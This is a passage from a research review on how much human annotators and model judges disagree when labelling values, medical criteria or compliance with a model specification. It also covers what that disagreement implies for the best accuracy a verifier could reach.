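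The largest set of human judgements comes from medicine. In HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's test of medical answers, physicians decide whether an answer meets a written criterion, such as one about asking the user for missing context. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. They covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one of 34 criteria, and exactly two physicians judged each case in 94% of them. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases and judged the criterion met 77% of the time. Those figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.37. Kappa for a typical single criterion is probably lower, because part of the overall figure reflects some criteria being easier to meet than others.

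For a subset of the questions, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether anything was uncertain. The physicians applying the criteria disagreed on 28% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, but on only 13% where medical knowledge itself was unsettled, the same rate as where nothing was uncertain. They also disagreed more about criteria with more evaluative wording, though the wording explained only about 1% of the variation. Giving physicians the missing facts might therefore help more than making the criteria more precise, but the missing facts explained only about 3%.

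Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested very long written rules at the technology company Cisco. Their definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long. People and models used such definitions to label 392 conversations from a safety benchmark. Berlin and Swanda counted how often three people, or three models, were not unanimous on whether someone was trying to cause or obtain harm.

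| Category | Three people, splits per 1,000 | Three models, splits per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

For non-violent crime, 301 splits per 1,000 mean that any two people disagreed on about 20% of the conversations. Berlin and Swanda found that annotators often filed a conversation under a neighbouring category instead of checking whether the given definition applied. Annotators also flagged things that only looked harmful, such as death threats with no identifiable target. Berlin and Swanda conclude that people can't keep such long rules in mind and that models should do the labelling.

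The comparison somewhat favours the models. The developers refined each definition by finding conversations on which models disagreed and rewriting the passages responsible. They used conversations outside the comparison, but they still tuned the wording to how models read it and did no similar tuning for people. The low figures for hate speech are weak evidence, because the benchmark has no hate-speech category and most of the agreement was probably that no hate speech was present.

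*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the study closest to a value verifier's task, found the least agreement. Three crowdworkers who specialise in AI tasks judged 60 answers, each against one statement from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The statements include avoiding sycophancy and being "rationally optimistic". Agreement was near random, with kappas of 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02.

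Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low kappa values to prevalence, since most answers were compliant. That is plausible, but a verifier has to catch the rare violations, and the crowdworkers seem to have agreed on few of them. If each crowdworker had flagged six of the 60 answers, the pair with the highest kappa would both have flagged about two of the same answers, and the other pairs one at most. The model judges agreed with each crowdworker at least as well as the other crowdworkers did, and Epstein and colleagues found something similar for Schwartz's values. With so few answers, though, the differences are too uncertain to rank people and models.

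| Study | People | Items | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CompOrca* | Two | 150 answers | Does it do what the request asked? | Kappa 0.93 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Six, two per answer | 90 answers | Does it commit one named violation? | Kappa 0.76 |
| *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* | Two | 202 rewritten dilemmas | Is it appropriate to its assigned value? | Kappa 0.53 |
| *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* | Two graduate students | 100 answers | How strongly does it reject or endorse, from 1 to 5? | Kappa 0.43 |
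| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians, mostly two per case | 29,511 cases | Does it meet one medical criterion? | Kappa roughly 0.37 |
| Berlin and Swanda | Three | 392 conversations | Is there an attempt at non-violent crime? | Pairs agree on about 80% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Three crowdworkers | 60 answers | Does it comply with one statement? | Kappas 0.23, 0.01, −0.02 |

Only the rewritten dilemmas, the human rights ratings and the Model Spec answers involve anything like a broad value, and they total 362 items. Other projects rely on compliance judgements without showing how far people agree on them. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), reviewers checked test questions about a written constitution, but each had a different set of 20, so only one reviewer judged each question. A strong model given the constitution chose the intended answer 98.3% of the time. The paper takes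 this as a sign that the constitution determines the answers, but the result doesn't show that two people reading the constitution would choose the same ones.

A model judge can agree with people about most answers and still differ from them mainly in one direction. In *The Culture Within* (2026), three people judged whether answers fitted a documented cultural norm, and their 105 judgements matched those of two model judges 86% and 87% of the time. When either model rated an answer as fitting the norm, people agreed 96% of the time, so nearly all the disagreements were about answers that the model had rejected. Training a policy on such a judge's score would penalise some answers that people find acceptable.

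### One specification, three model judges

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, asked model judges a much broader question, whether an answer complied with the entire Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the spec, a user's request and an answer from an OpenAI model, and labelled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The researchers made the requests hard on purpose by generating them to force a choice between two legitimate values. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time on whether there was a problem, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.42. No people judged the same answers, so human agreement on them is unknown.

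Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. A stricter threshold explains only some of the disagreement. If Claude had differed from o3 only in being stricter, it would have flagged every answer that o3 flagged. The published rates imply that about 10% of the answers were flagged by o3 but not by Claude, and about 23% by Claude but not by o3.

Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements to different readings of the principles. One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. When rating this response against the principle of factual accuracy, o3 found it compliant because nothing in the curriculum was false, while Claude found it in violation because it deliberately left out two well-established theories. Another user asked the model to rewrite a great-grandmother's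 account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini rated the refusal as acceptable, polite pushback in the user's interest. Claude rated it as a violation because the Model Spec allows users to have their own material transformed even when it is sensitive.

In a third case, Claude was more lenient than o3. A user had asked for a bank's loan-assessment algorithm, and the model gave a simplified example for educational purposes. The two judges applied different parts of the document, with Claude finding that the answer revealed nothing confidential and o3 finding that it lacked the disclaimer needed for financial advice.

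Judges can disagree about compliance simply because a specification is long. Ahmed and colleagues divided the Model Spec into 46 statements. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of compliant answers under each statement, independently, that judge would flag 37% of the answers that comply with all 46. Two such judges who erred on different answers would often disagree on the overall verdict. Asking about one principle at a time avoids this problem but leaves open what to do when principles conflict.

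The failure rate depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most from one another, all five models failed the check 9.7% of the time by majority vote of the judges, and 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough. Answers can also differ greatly even when the judges approve all of them. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused and passed, but some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternative.

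### When models agree, are they right?

If judges made mistakes independently, agreement among many of them would be strong evidence. Nine judges that were each wrong 20% of the time would all be wrong together about once in two million cases. Models learn from similar data, however, and may make the same mistakes. Researchers measure this by comparing each judge with a reference answer and calculating how strongly the judges' errors correlate. With $n$ judges and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel is worth

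$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. As $n$ grows, this number approaches $1/\bar\rho$ and never passes it. At a correlation of 0.36, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than three.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), *SynthAVE* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) each report such a measurement. The last column of the table and the correlation for the ten-judge panel are calculated from the formula.

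| Study | Judges | Task | Mean error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Limit with more judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | Classification with labels such as "contradiction" | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | Online shopping data | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | Which of two answers is better | about 0.21 | 3.5 | about 4.9 |

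In the nine-judge study, all nine judges were right on 290 of about 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. About half of the judges' errors on those 51 items came from choosing "contradiction" too readily. Some of the reference labels may be wrong, which would make the judges look less accurate than they are.

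Using models from different companies only partly reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that model family, prompt style and training seed did not simply explain the shared errors. Berlin and Swanda's three models came from three companies but may still share errors, so their greater unanimity does not by itself show greater accuracy. People can share errors too, as that study's annotators did when they confused neighbouring categories.

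Agreement among a model's repeated verdicts is still somewhat informative when the task is simple. For *CompOrca*, a model judged each answer five times. When all five verdicts were the same, they matched the human label on an estimated 97% of the dataset. When four verdicts were "compliant" and one was "non-compliant", people agreed with the "non-compliant" verdict 55% of the time, so a majority vote would have been wrong more often than right.

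None of these measurements concerns compliance with a value, where the reference answer would have to come from people who may disagree. In an example from Ahmed and colleagues, a user wrote that a friend was lying unconscious beside a pool, that an ambulance was on its way, and that nobody else there knew CPR. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash all gave instructions. When the same three models acted as judges, they all marked every answer as non-compliant with an OpenAI rule called "prevent imminent harm". Under that rule, the assistant should try to prevent harm, but should also disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the rule's narrow wording and missed its purpose. A reader who took the wording as binding would say that the judges were right and that OpenAI should rewrite the rule.

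## How much of the disagreement is error, and how much is a real difference between readers?

Two annotators who label a text differently may read it in different ways, or one of them may have made a mistake and would choose another label if asked again. Both kinds of disagreement lower kappa and alpha in the same way. Researchers usually have to ask the same people to label the text again to tell them apart, and few do. In two studies that did, random error accounts for roughly two-fifths of the disagreement in one and three-quarters in the other.

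### What goes into a label

Suppose readers rate from 0 to 10 how strongly the newsletter's sentence about school streets expresses security. A simple model treats the rating that annotator $j$ gives text $i$ as a sum of four parts:

$$y_{ij} = s_i + a_j + r_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

The shared reading, $s_i$, is the average rating that all the readers of interest would give the text, say 4. One annotator, Anna, rates every text a point higher than most people do, so her leaning, $a_j$, is 1. A car once hit her child outside a school, so she rates this sentence another two points higher for security ($r_{ij}=2$). Today she is distracted and rates it a point lower than she usually would ($e_{ij}=-1$). Her rating is therefore $4+1+2-1=6$. With yes-or-no labels, the same four parts raise or lower the chance of a "yes".

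If $n$ annotators drawn at random from the whole population each rate the text once, averaging their ratings shrinks all of the last three parts, dividing their combined variance by $n$. But annotators are rarely a random sample. If they are all students who share Anna's leaning, a thousand of them will average 5 instead of 4, and only a different mix of people can correct that. The same is true of a reading of one particular text that the whole group shares. Random error shrinks whoever the annotators are, as long as their errors are independent, and it is the only part that shrinks when the same person labels the text several times.

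Generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of measurement, turns these parts into reliability scores. In the notation used here, the two coefficients that *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) defines become, for $n$ annotators who all label every text:

$$G = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{re}^2/n} \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + (\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{re}^2)/n}$$

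$G$ measures how reliably the average ratings order the texts, so a leaning that raises every text's rating equally doesn't affect it. $\Phi$ measures how reliable the ratings themselves are, including the effect of such leanings, which makes it more relevant to a verifier with a fixed cutoff. Both use a single term, $\sigma_{re}^2$, for the annotator's reading of the text and random error. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) points out that these two sources of variation are confounded when each annotator rates each item only once.

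Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in the HealthBench physicians' judgements to how lenient each physician is in general, 15.8% to the criterion and 81.8% to everything else. They interpret the last figure as physicians' differing views of particular cases plus random error. But it must also include real differences between the answers, because their model has no term for the individual case. If we roughly correct for this using the 22.5% disagreement rate, about 22% of the total variance comes from differences between answers that physicians agree on, and about 60% from differing views and random error.

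Differences in how strictly physicians grade therefore explain very little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. It is still unknown how much of the 60% is lasting opinion and how much is error.

### Two causes with the same kappa

Suppose we have a large set of texts, half of which most readers would label "for" and half "against". With *random slips*, every annotator departs from the usual reading at random 20% of the time. With *lasting readings*, nobody slips, but for each text a fixed 20% of people always read it the other way, and this group varies from text to text.

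In both cases, two annotators agree 68% of the time, because they either both give the usual reading (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both give the other one (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.36. The two cases give different results only when the same people label the texts again.

| | Random slips | Lasting readings |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 68% | 68% |
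| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| An annotator matches their own earlier label | 68% | 100% |
| The majority of three annotators gives the usual reading | 90% | 90% |
| Two annotators agree after each labels three times and keeps their own most frequent answer | 81% | 68% |

Adding annotators moves the majority label toward the usual reading, whether people disagree because of random slips or because of lasting differences in how they read the text. This removes mistakes if the disagreement comes from slips, but if the differences are lasting, it hides how one reader in five understands the text.

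If the same fifth of annotators disagreed with the rest on every text, a researcher could identify them from one round of labels, because they would always agree with one another. Real annotators probably fall between these patterns. Ren and colleagues could predict part of each Twitter annotator's labels from that person's other labels, so some of the differences between those annotators are lasting.

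Repeat labels also give an estimate for mixed cases. Two labels from one person differ only through random error, while labels from two people can differ for any of the reasons in the model. The share of disagreement due to random error is therefore roughly

$$\frac{1-\text{agreement within annotators}}{1-\text{agreement between annotators}}$$

The estimated share of disagreement due to error is 100% if people differ only because of random slips, and zero if they differ only because of lasting differences in how they read the text. The estimate is too low if people remember their first answers and repeat them, and it counts a change of mind as error.

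### What happens when people label again

In *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of those concerned machine translation. They then had 16 American crowdworkers label 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. They took 50 texts from each of four existing datasets, choosing ones on which the original annotators had disagreed.

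The last column of the table applies the formula above to their results.

| Task | Agreement between annotators | Agreement within annotators | Disagreement due to random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
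| Does a word such as "it" refer to anything? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

Much of the apparent disagreement between annotators came from individuals labelling inconsistently. Average Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.04 between annotators and only 0.23 between each annotator's own repeated labels. A few careless annotators can't explain this, because individual self-agreement ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%. But there were only 16 annotators, and the texts were chosen for being contested, so random error may account for a different share of the disagreement over ordinary texts.

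Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to diagnose individual texts. Their matrix has four cells:

| | Low agreement between annotators | High agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement within annotators** | Differing perspectives | Straightforward text |
| **Low agreement within annotators** | Ambiguous or difficult text, or poor labelling | Systematic errors or changed values |

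About 40% of the texts fell in the matrix's "straightforward" cell, 36.5% in "ambiguous" and 14.5% in "perspectives". To check these classifications, two researchers read the texts and marked them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their marks had no significant relation to the agreement figures, and Abercrombie and colleagues concluded that they had failed to validate the matrix. The test was weak because the two researchers barely agreed on these marks for some tasks, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. Comparing agreement within and between people still separates error from lasting differences across a whole dataset, but it can't reliably show why a particular text was labelled inconsistently.

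Moral choices appear to be more stable. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 52 participants saw the same six pairs of patients, mixed in with other pairs, up to 20 times over two weeks. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited longer and would be able to work more hours. About 63% of the answers favoured the first patient.

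On the three controversial pairs, participants departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. On the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, they did so 1% of the time or less. Allowing for differences between participants, a person who answered a controversial pair twice would give different answers about 20% of the time, while two different people would disagree 40% to 50% of the time. Random error therefore accounts for a little over two-fifths of the disagreement, and lasting differences between people account for the rest.

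Several features of the study may have raised stability. It stated the patients' circumstances outright, so participants did not have to infer anything from an author's wording. They also saw each pair many times, and the analysis left out 30 people who had answered fewer than half of the questions. Choosing who deserves a kidney is also different from judging which value a sentence expresses. The ValuesML and Moral Foundations Twitter coefficients cannot be split in a comparable way, because they compare different people's labels.

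People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to have caused the changes. The changes were most common when a participant's priorities, estimated from all their answers, favoured the two patients almost equally. Changes modelled as random error can therefore come from hard choices as well as from inattention.

People comparing chatbot answers are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their choices after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices they first marked "slightly better" were less consistent, so the researchers tested their models on the "much better" choices alone. This makes the test less noisy but leaves out the close calls, much as the SemEval researchers left out contested tweets.

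Adding up many answers cancels some of this error. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports on 200 people who took a personality questionnaire twice, two weeks apart. They gave the same answer to only 58% of the questions, but their overall trait scores from the two sessions correlated at 0.88.

### What a repeat cannot show

An annotator can be consistent and still misunderstand the task. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people rating how "helpful" an answer is. One takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each may rate consistently, but they are rating different things. A clearer question would resolve this kind of disagreement, but people who understand the question and hold different values will still disagree.

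Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that some labels reflect no opinion at all. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. They had no view and answered to be cooperative. Annotators who must rate an unfamiliar moral question may do the same. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a person who chooses one answer 75% of the time has a weak preference worth recording, but a developer learns nothing about values from an answer with no preference behind it.

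Removing the most inconsistent annotators from one dataset of harm ratings changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any annotators would flip some close majorities. But the average rating also moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, which suggests that the inconsistent annotators' ratings were skewed in one direction. The same people can evidently be both inconsistent and biased, so random error in a dataset doesn't guarantee that the rest of its labels are neutral.

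Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, points out that repeating a task can introduce biases and proposes instead checking whether an annotator's comparisons are consistent with each other. An annotator who ranks the first text above the second and the second above the third should also rank the first above the third.

### Can anyone tell which texts will divide readers?

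If annotators made mistakes equally often on every text, nobody could predict which texts they would disagree on. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this for the arguments that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had collected, using eight values and the four annotators with the most texts in common.

A model trained to predict directly whether annotators disagreed reached an F1 score of 0.70, or 0.80 with a larger language model, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. Predicting each annotator's labels and then checking for differences worked much worse, scoring 0.25 to 0.36. Homayounirad and colleagues conclude that predicted labels may not capture individual readings well enough. But these scores probably exaggerate the gap between the methods, because the researchers balanced contested and uncontested arguments for the direct method and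 could not do so for the label-based one, and F1 is usually lower when the target cases are rarer.

Their result shows that disagreement depends on the text, but not that each annotator would read it the same way again. People also make more random errors on hard texts, as the kidney study showed for hard choices, and a model could learn to recognise hard texts. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that the differences they predict may be mixed with noise.

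Predicting disagreement among the HealthBench physicians was much harder. Using features such as length and wording, Borgohain and Mariathas ranked a contested case above an uncontested one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing.

Lindahl (2024), in *Disagreement in Argumentation Annotation*, read through disputed cases from a set of Swedish political tweets. Four annotators had marked what the writer of each tweet was for or against. One tweet began by saying that not discriminating between people is a matter of showing respect. One annotator marked the whole sentence as something the writer favours. Two others left out the opening "To not" and marked the rest as something the writer opposes. All three understood the tweet the same way, even though they gave it opposite labels.

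Most of the disagreement was about what to mark, not which side the writer took. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.4 when the calculation included unmarked words and 0.86 for the choice between positive and negative. Lindahl found few plain mistakes and concluded that many of the differing labels were equally plausible, but did so without having the annotators label the texts again. When the annotators discussed passages that only one of them had marked, the others often ended up agreeing with that person, so some may have overlooked the passage. Lindahl cites a 2022 study of political debates by Hautli-Janisz and colleagues in which annotation errors caused most of the disagreement.

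Annotators can also choose the same label but read the text differently. Three annotators working on text from a Swedish forum marked exactly the same passage as an argument that a three-year-old can't be expected to be grateful to a parent. When they summarised it, one wrote that the child had nothing to be grateful for, and another that the child was too young to understand the parent's sacrifice. An agreement coefficient would count their markings as a perfect match.

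### When many annotators are in the same state

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that when annotators work under sustained strain, their errors may not be independent. People who have read distressing material for hours might start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort, and colleagues with the same employer and workload might shift in the same direction.

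Suppose annotators are under strain for a fraction $f$ of their judgements, and strain raises the chance that they prefer the comforting answer by $\delta$. The average preference then moves towards the comforting answer by $f\delta$. With $f=0.20$ and $\delta=0.15$, a choice that would have split evenly becomes 53% to 47%, and hiring more people under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift. Shared conditions also make the data less precise. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and their judgements within a group correlate at 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people.

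These numbers are illustrative, and the paper offers a framework for testing the idea. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a shift among people who compare chatbot answers. The evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation, where workers review violent and abusive posts. They propose checking whether preferences drift during a session or after exposure to sensitive material, and say stable preferences would weaken their hypothesis.

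Such a shift would also be easy to misclassify. If annotators labelled the texts again after a rest, their changed answers would look like random error, even though the original errors were all in the same direction. If they repeated the work under the same strain, they might give the same answers as before and appear to hold a lasting view.

### A fault to remove, or information to keep?

Some researchers treat disagreement as labelling error. *(De)Noise* (2024), for example, studies ways to reduce inconsistency between human decision-makers. This view is strongest when people apply a common rule, because the outcome shouldn't depend on who judges an answer. If disagreement is mostly error, training and clearer instructions should reduce it, dissenters should often change their answers when they hear the other side's reasons, and people should contradict themselves almost as often as they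 contradict one another.

Others, including Lindahl, as well as Homayounirad and colleagues, think disagreement often carries information about how people understand a text. When it does, a single label misrepresents the text's effect on its readers. If this view is right, people should match their own earlier labels much more often than they match other people's, and knowing who the annotator is should help predict the label. A new sample of similar people should split in roughly the same way, and training annotators should stop improving agreement well before agreement is perfect.

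There is evidence for both views. The crowdworkers often contradicted themselves and the Swedish annotators gave way in discussion, which fits the view that disagreement is error. The kidney study fits better with real differences between readers, as do the Twitter annotators' predictable habits and the links that Epstein and colleagues found between people's own values and the values they saw in posts. The ValuesML teams also met for a year without visibly improving agreement, which makes it less likely that training would remove most disagreement.

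Whether a lasting difference between readers counts as error depends partly on what the label is for. In a study of value expression, if a fifth of readers consistently see a different value in a text, their reading is part of what the researcher wants to measure. When the task is to judge compliance with a rule, two annotators who consistently interpret the rule differently can't both be applying it as its writer intended, unless the writer meant to leave the interpretation to them.

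## Does human disagreement limit how accurate a verifier can be?

Disagreement does limit how accurate a verifier can be, but the limit depends on whose labels count as correct. It is usually higher than the level of agreement between annotators, although many researchers have assumed the two are equal. Suppose two people give the same label to 68% of texts. Mistakes by either person can cause them to disagree, while a model that has learned the common reading can match each person except when that person makes a mistake. The model can therefore match either of them on more than 68% of texts.

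The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. On Albanian and Spanish tweets, its classifier did barely better than chance but came very close to the annotators' agreement. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen quoted six papers that asserted such a limit. None cited a source for it, and a professional literature search service couldn't find one either.

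Boguslav and Cohen also found 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between annotators. The systems' median score was 0.84, compared with a median agreement of 0.75. One of the tasks was to detect deception in data from real trials, which people do only slightly better than chance. Whether a witness lied is a fact that doesn't depend on annotators, so their poor agreement is weak evidence of how well a program could do. No such fact determines which value a sentence expresses, so a researcher has to choose which people's labels to treat as correct.

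### One person, a panel or most of the population

A researcher can score a verifier against one annotator's label, against the majority label of a panel, or against the reading most of the population would give. In the earlier example of random slips, each annotator gives the shared reading 80% of the time, and two annotators agree 68% of the time.

A perfect verifier always gives the shared reading, so it matches one annotator 80% of the time. It matches the majority of three annotators whenever at least two of them give the shared reading, which has a probability of $0.8^3 + 3(0.8^2)(0.2) = 0.896$. For a panel of $n$ annotators, where $n$ is odd and each gives the shared reading with probability $p$, the verifier's score is

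$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

A verifier that always matches the population's reading would score 94.2% against the majority of five annotators. Its score would be below 100% with any finite panel. A human annotator would score only 74% against a majority of three other people and 77% against a majority of five.

These ceilings depend on how disagreement is spread over the texts. Two people would also agree 68% of the time if readers were unanimous on 36% of texts and evenly split on the other 64%. No model can do better than chance on the evenly split texts, even with a larger panel.

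| | Every text splits readers 80 to 20 | 36% of texts unanimous, 64% split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 68% | 68% |
| Perfect verifier against one annotator | 80% | 68% |
| Perfect verifier against a majority of three | 89.6% | 68% |
| Perfect verifier against a majority of five | 94.2% | 68% |

If two randomly chosen people agree on a share $A$ of yes-or-no labels, and $A$ is at least one half, the best possible verifier would match a randomly chosen person on a share of labels between $A$ and $\frac{1}{2}(1+\sqrt{2A-1})$. The HealthBench physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so the best possible verifier would match a randomly chosen physician on somewhere between 78% and 87% of them.

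The scores in the first column are the same whether the 20% are slips or lasting minority readings. But if they are minority readings, a verifier that gives everyone the same answer can never satisfy more than 80% of people. The 94.2% score against a panel of five obscures this limit, because the minority reading is less likely to win a majority in a larger panel.

A verifier that knows who the annotator is could in principle match every annotator every time, if they disagree because they consistently read the text differently. If they disagree because of random slips, knowing the annotator wouldn't help, and the verifier's accuracy would still be limited to 80%.

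A panel of annotators can also misrepresent the population. Suppose 60% of the population reads a text one way, but only 40% of annotators do. A single annotator gives the population's majority reading 40% of the time, a majority of three gives it 35% of the time, and a majority of five 32%. Adding annotators from the same pool makes the label more consistent but less likely to match the population's majority reading.

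### Learning from labels that contain mistakes

A real verifier has to learn the shared reading from imperfect labels. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated this with two annotators. Each text was a single number, and the higher the number, the more likely each annotator was to say yes. The annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training texts, and both labelled the same 100 test texts. A simple statistical model trained on their combined labels agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. Its average F1 against them was 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the two annotators, and its Cohen's kappa was about 0.35, compared with 0.16.

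Both simulated annotators followed the same rule, so they were equivalent to one person labelling the test texts twice. A model can therefore match a person more often than that person matches their own earlier labels.

Richie and colleagues then complicated the simulation by giving the annotators different thresholds, varying how consistent they were, and hiding from the model a second number that the annotators used. In half of the conditions, they made the model answer as noisily as the annotators. The model still scored higher than the annotators' agreement in most of the 54 conditions. In every condition where it didn't, it lacked some of the information the annotators had, and in all but one of those it also answered noisily.

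The model's lead grew when the annotators' thresholds differed, because the model learned a threshold between theirs, which put it closer to each annotator than they were to each other. Its higher score doesn't mean that this compromise is a better reading of the text. If one annotator thinks any firm recommendation violates a user's autonomy and another objects only to threats, a verifier trained on both may learn a standard that neither of them holds.

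The simulated texts were also far simpler than real language, and the model had roughly the right form for them. A verifier that misses irony or lacks the context of a post can easily agree with people less than they agree with each other. In the simulations, higher agreement tended to go with higher model scores (correlation 0.48), so low agreement is still a warning that a verifier may be less accurate, even though it doesn't set the limit on accuracy.

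### Scoring a model against what people usually think

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, tried to remove slips from the test while keeping lasting disagreement. They defined a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same text many times without remembering their earlier answers. If people depart from their primary label with probability $q$, two yes-or-no labels from the same person differ with probability $r = 2q(1-q)$. Repeat labels therefore give an estimate of $q$:

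$$q = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

The researchers estimated $q$ separately for texts with different levels of disagreement, since people may slip more often on contested ones. In a large set of online comments labeled as toxic or not, annotators contradicted themselves 29% of the time on comments that split them about 60 to 40, which gives a $q$ of about 0.18. Removing the estimated slips changes the split to roughly 65 to 35, so most of the disagreement on such comments remains.

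Gordon and colleagues then scored a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label. It would get a perfect score on an ordinary test that counts the majority label as correct. The table shows how often it matches individual annotators' labels.

| Task | Accuracy against the original labels | Accuracy against estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is an article credible? | 49.1% | 62.6% |
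| How adult is a web page's content? | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Which object is in a picture? | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Which sense does a word have? | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Slips explain part of the disagreement about credibility but almost none of the disagreement about adult content. The credibility figure is less certain because that dataset had only 50 articles and, without repeat labels, the researchers had to estimate slips from patterns across annotators.

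Gordon and colleagues measured how well a classifier ranks toxic comments above others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A real classifier scored 0.973 on the ordinary test but 0.726 against primary labels. The imaginary classifier scored 0.734, which they treat as the highest score any classifier could get.

That is right for accuracy, because the majority label is always the best single answer, but not for ranking. The imaginary classifier gives the same score to a comment that 55% of people find toxic and one that 95% find toxic. A classifier that estimated those percentages could rank the second comment higher and score above 0.734. A verifier that gives graded scores can therefore do better on this measure than one that only outputs yes or no.

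The correction is also incomplete. Gordon and colleagues tested it on 2,662 cases in which an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, so that they could see the annotator's most frequent answer. Their method moved the accuracy estimate only 27% of the way toward the accuracy measured against those most frequent answers.

### Estimating a ceiling from three labels

To calculate the ceiling on a verifier's accuracy, a researcher needs to know what share of people would choose each label, but many datasets have only two or three annotators per text. If 80% of readers would say yes to a question, three annotators will still be unanimous 52% of the time. A researcher who assumes that all readers would split the way the three annotators did would estimate the unavoidable error at 16% on average, when it is 20%.

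Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, measured how much such estimates vary. The main dataset, GoEmotions, consists of texts labelled with emotions by an average of 3.4 annotators each. Inoshita keeps apart three ways of scoring a classifier: against one random annotator, against a majority vote, and against the shares of people who chose each label. For one random annotator, the unavoidable error on text $i$ is

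$$e_i^* = 1-\max_y p_i(y)$$

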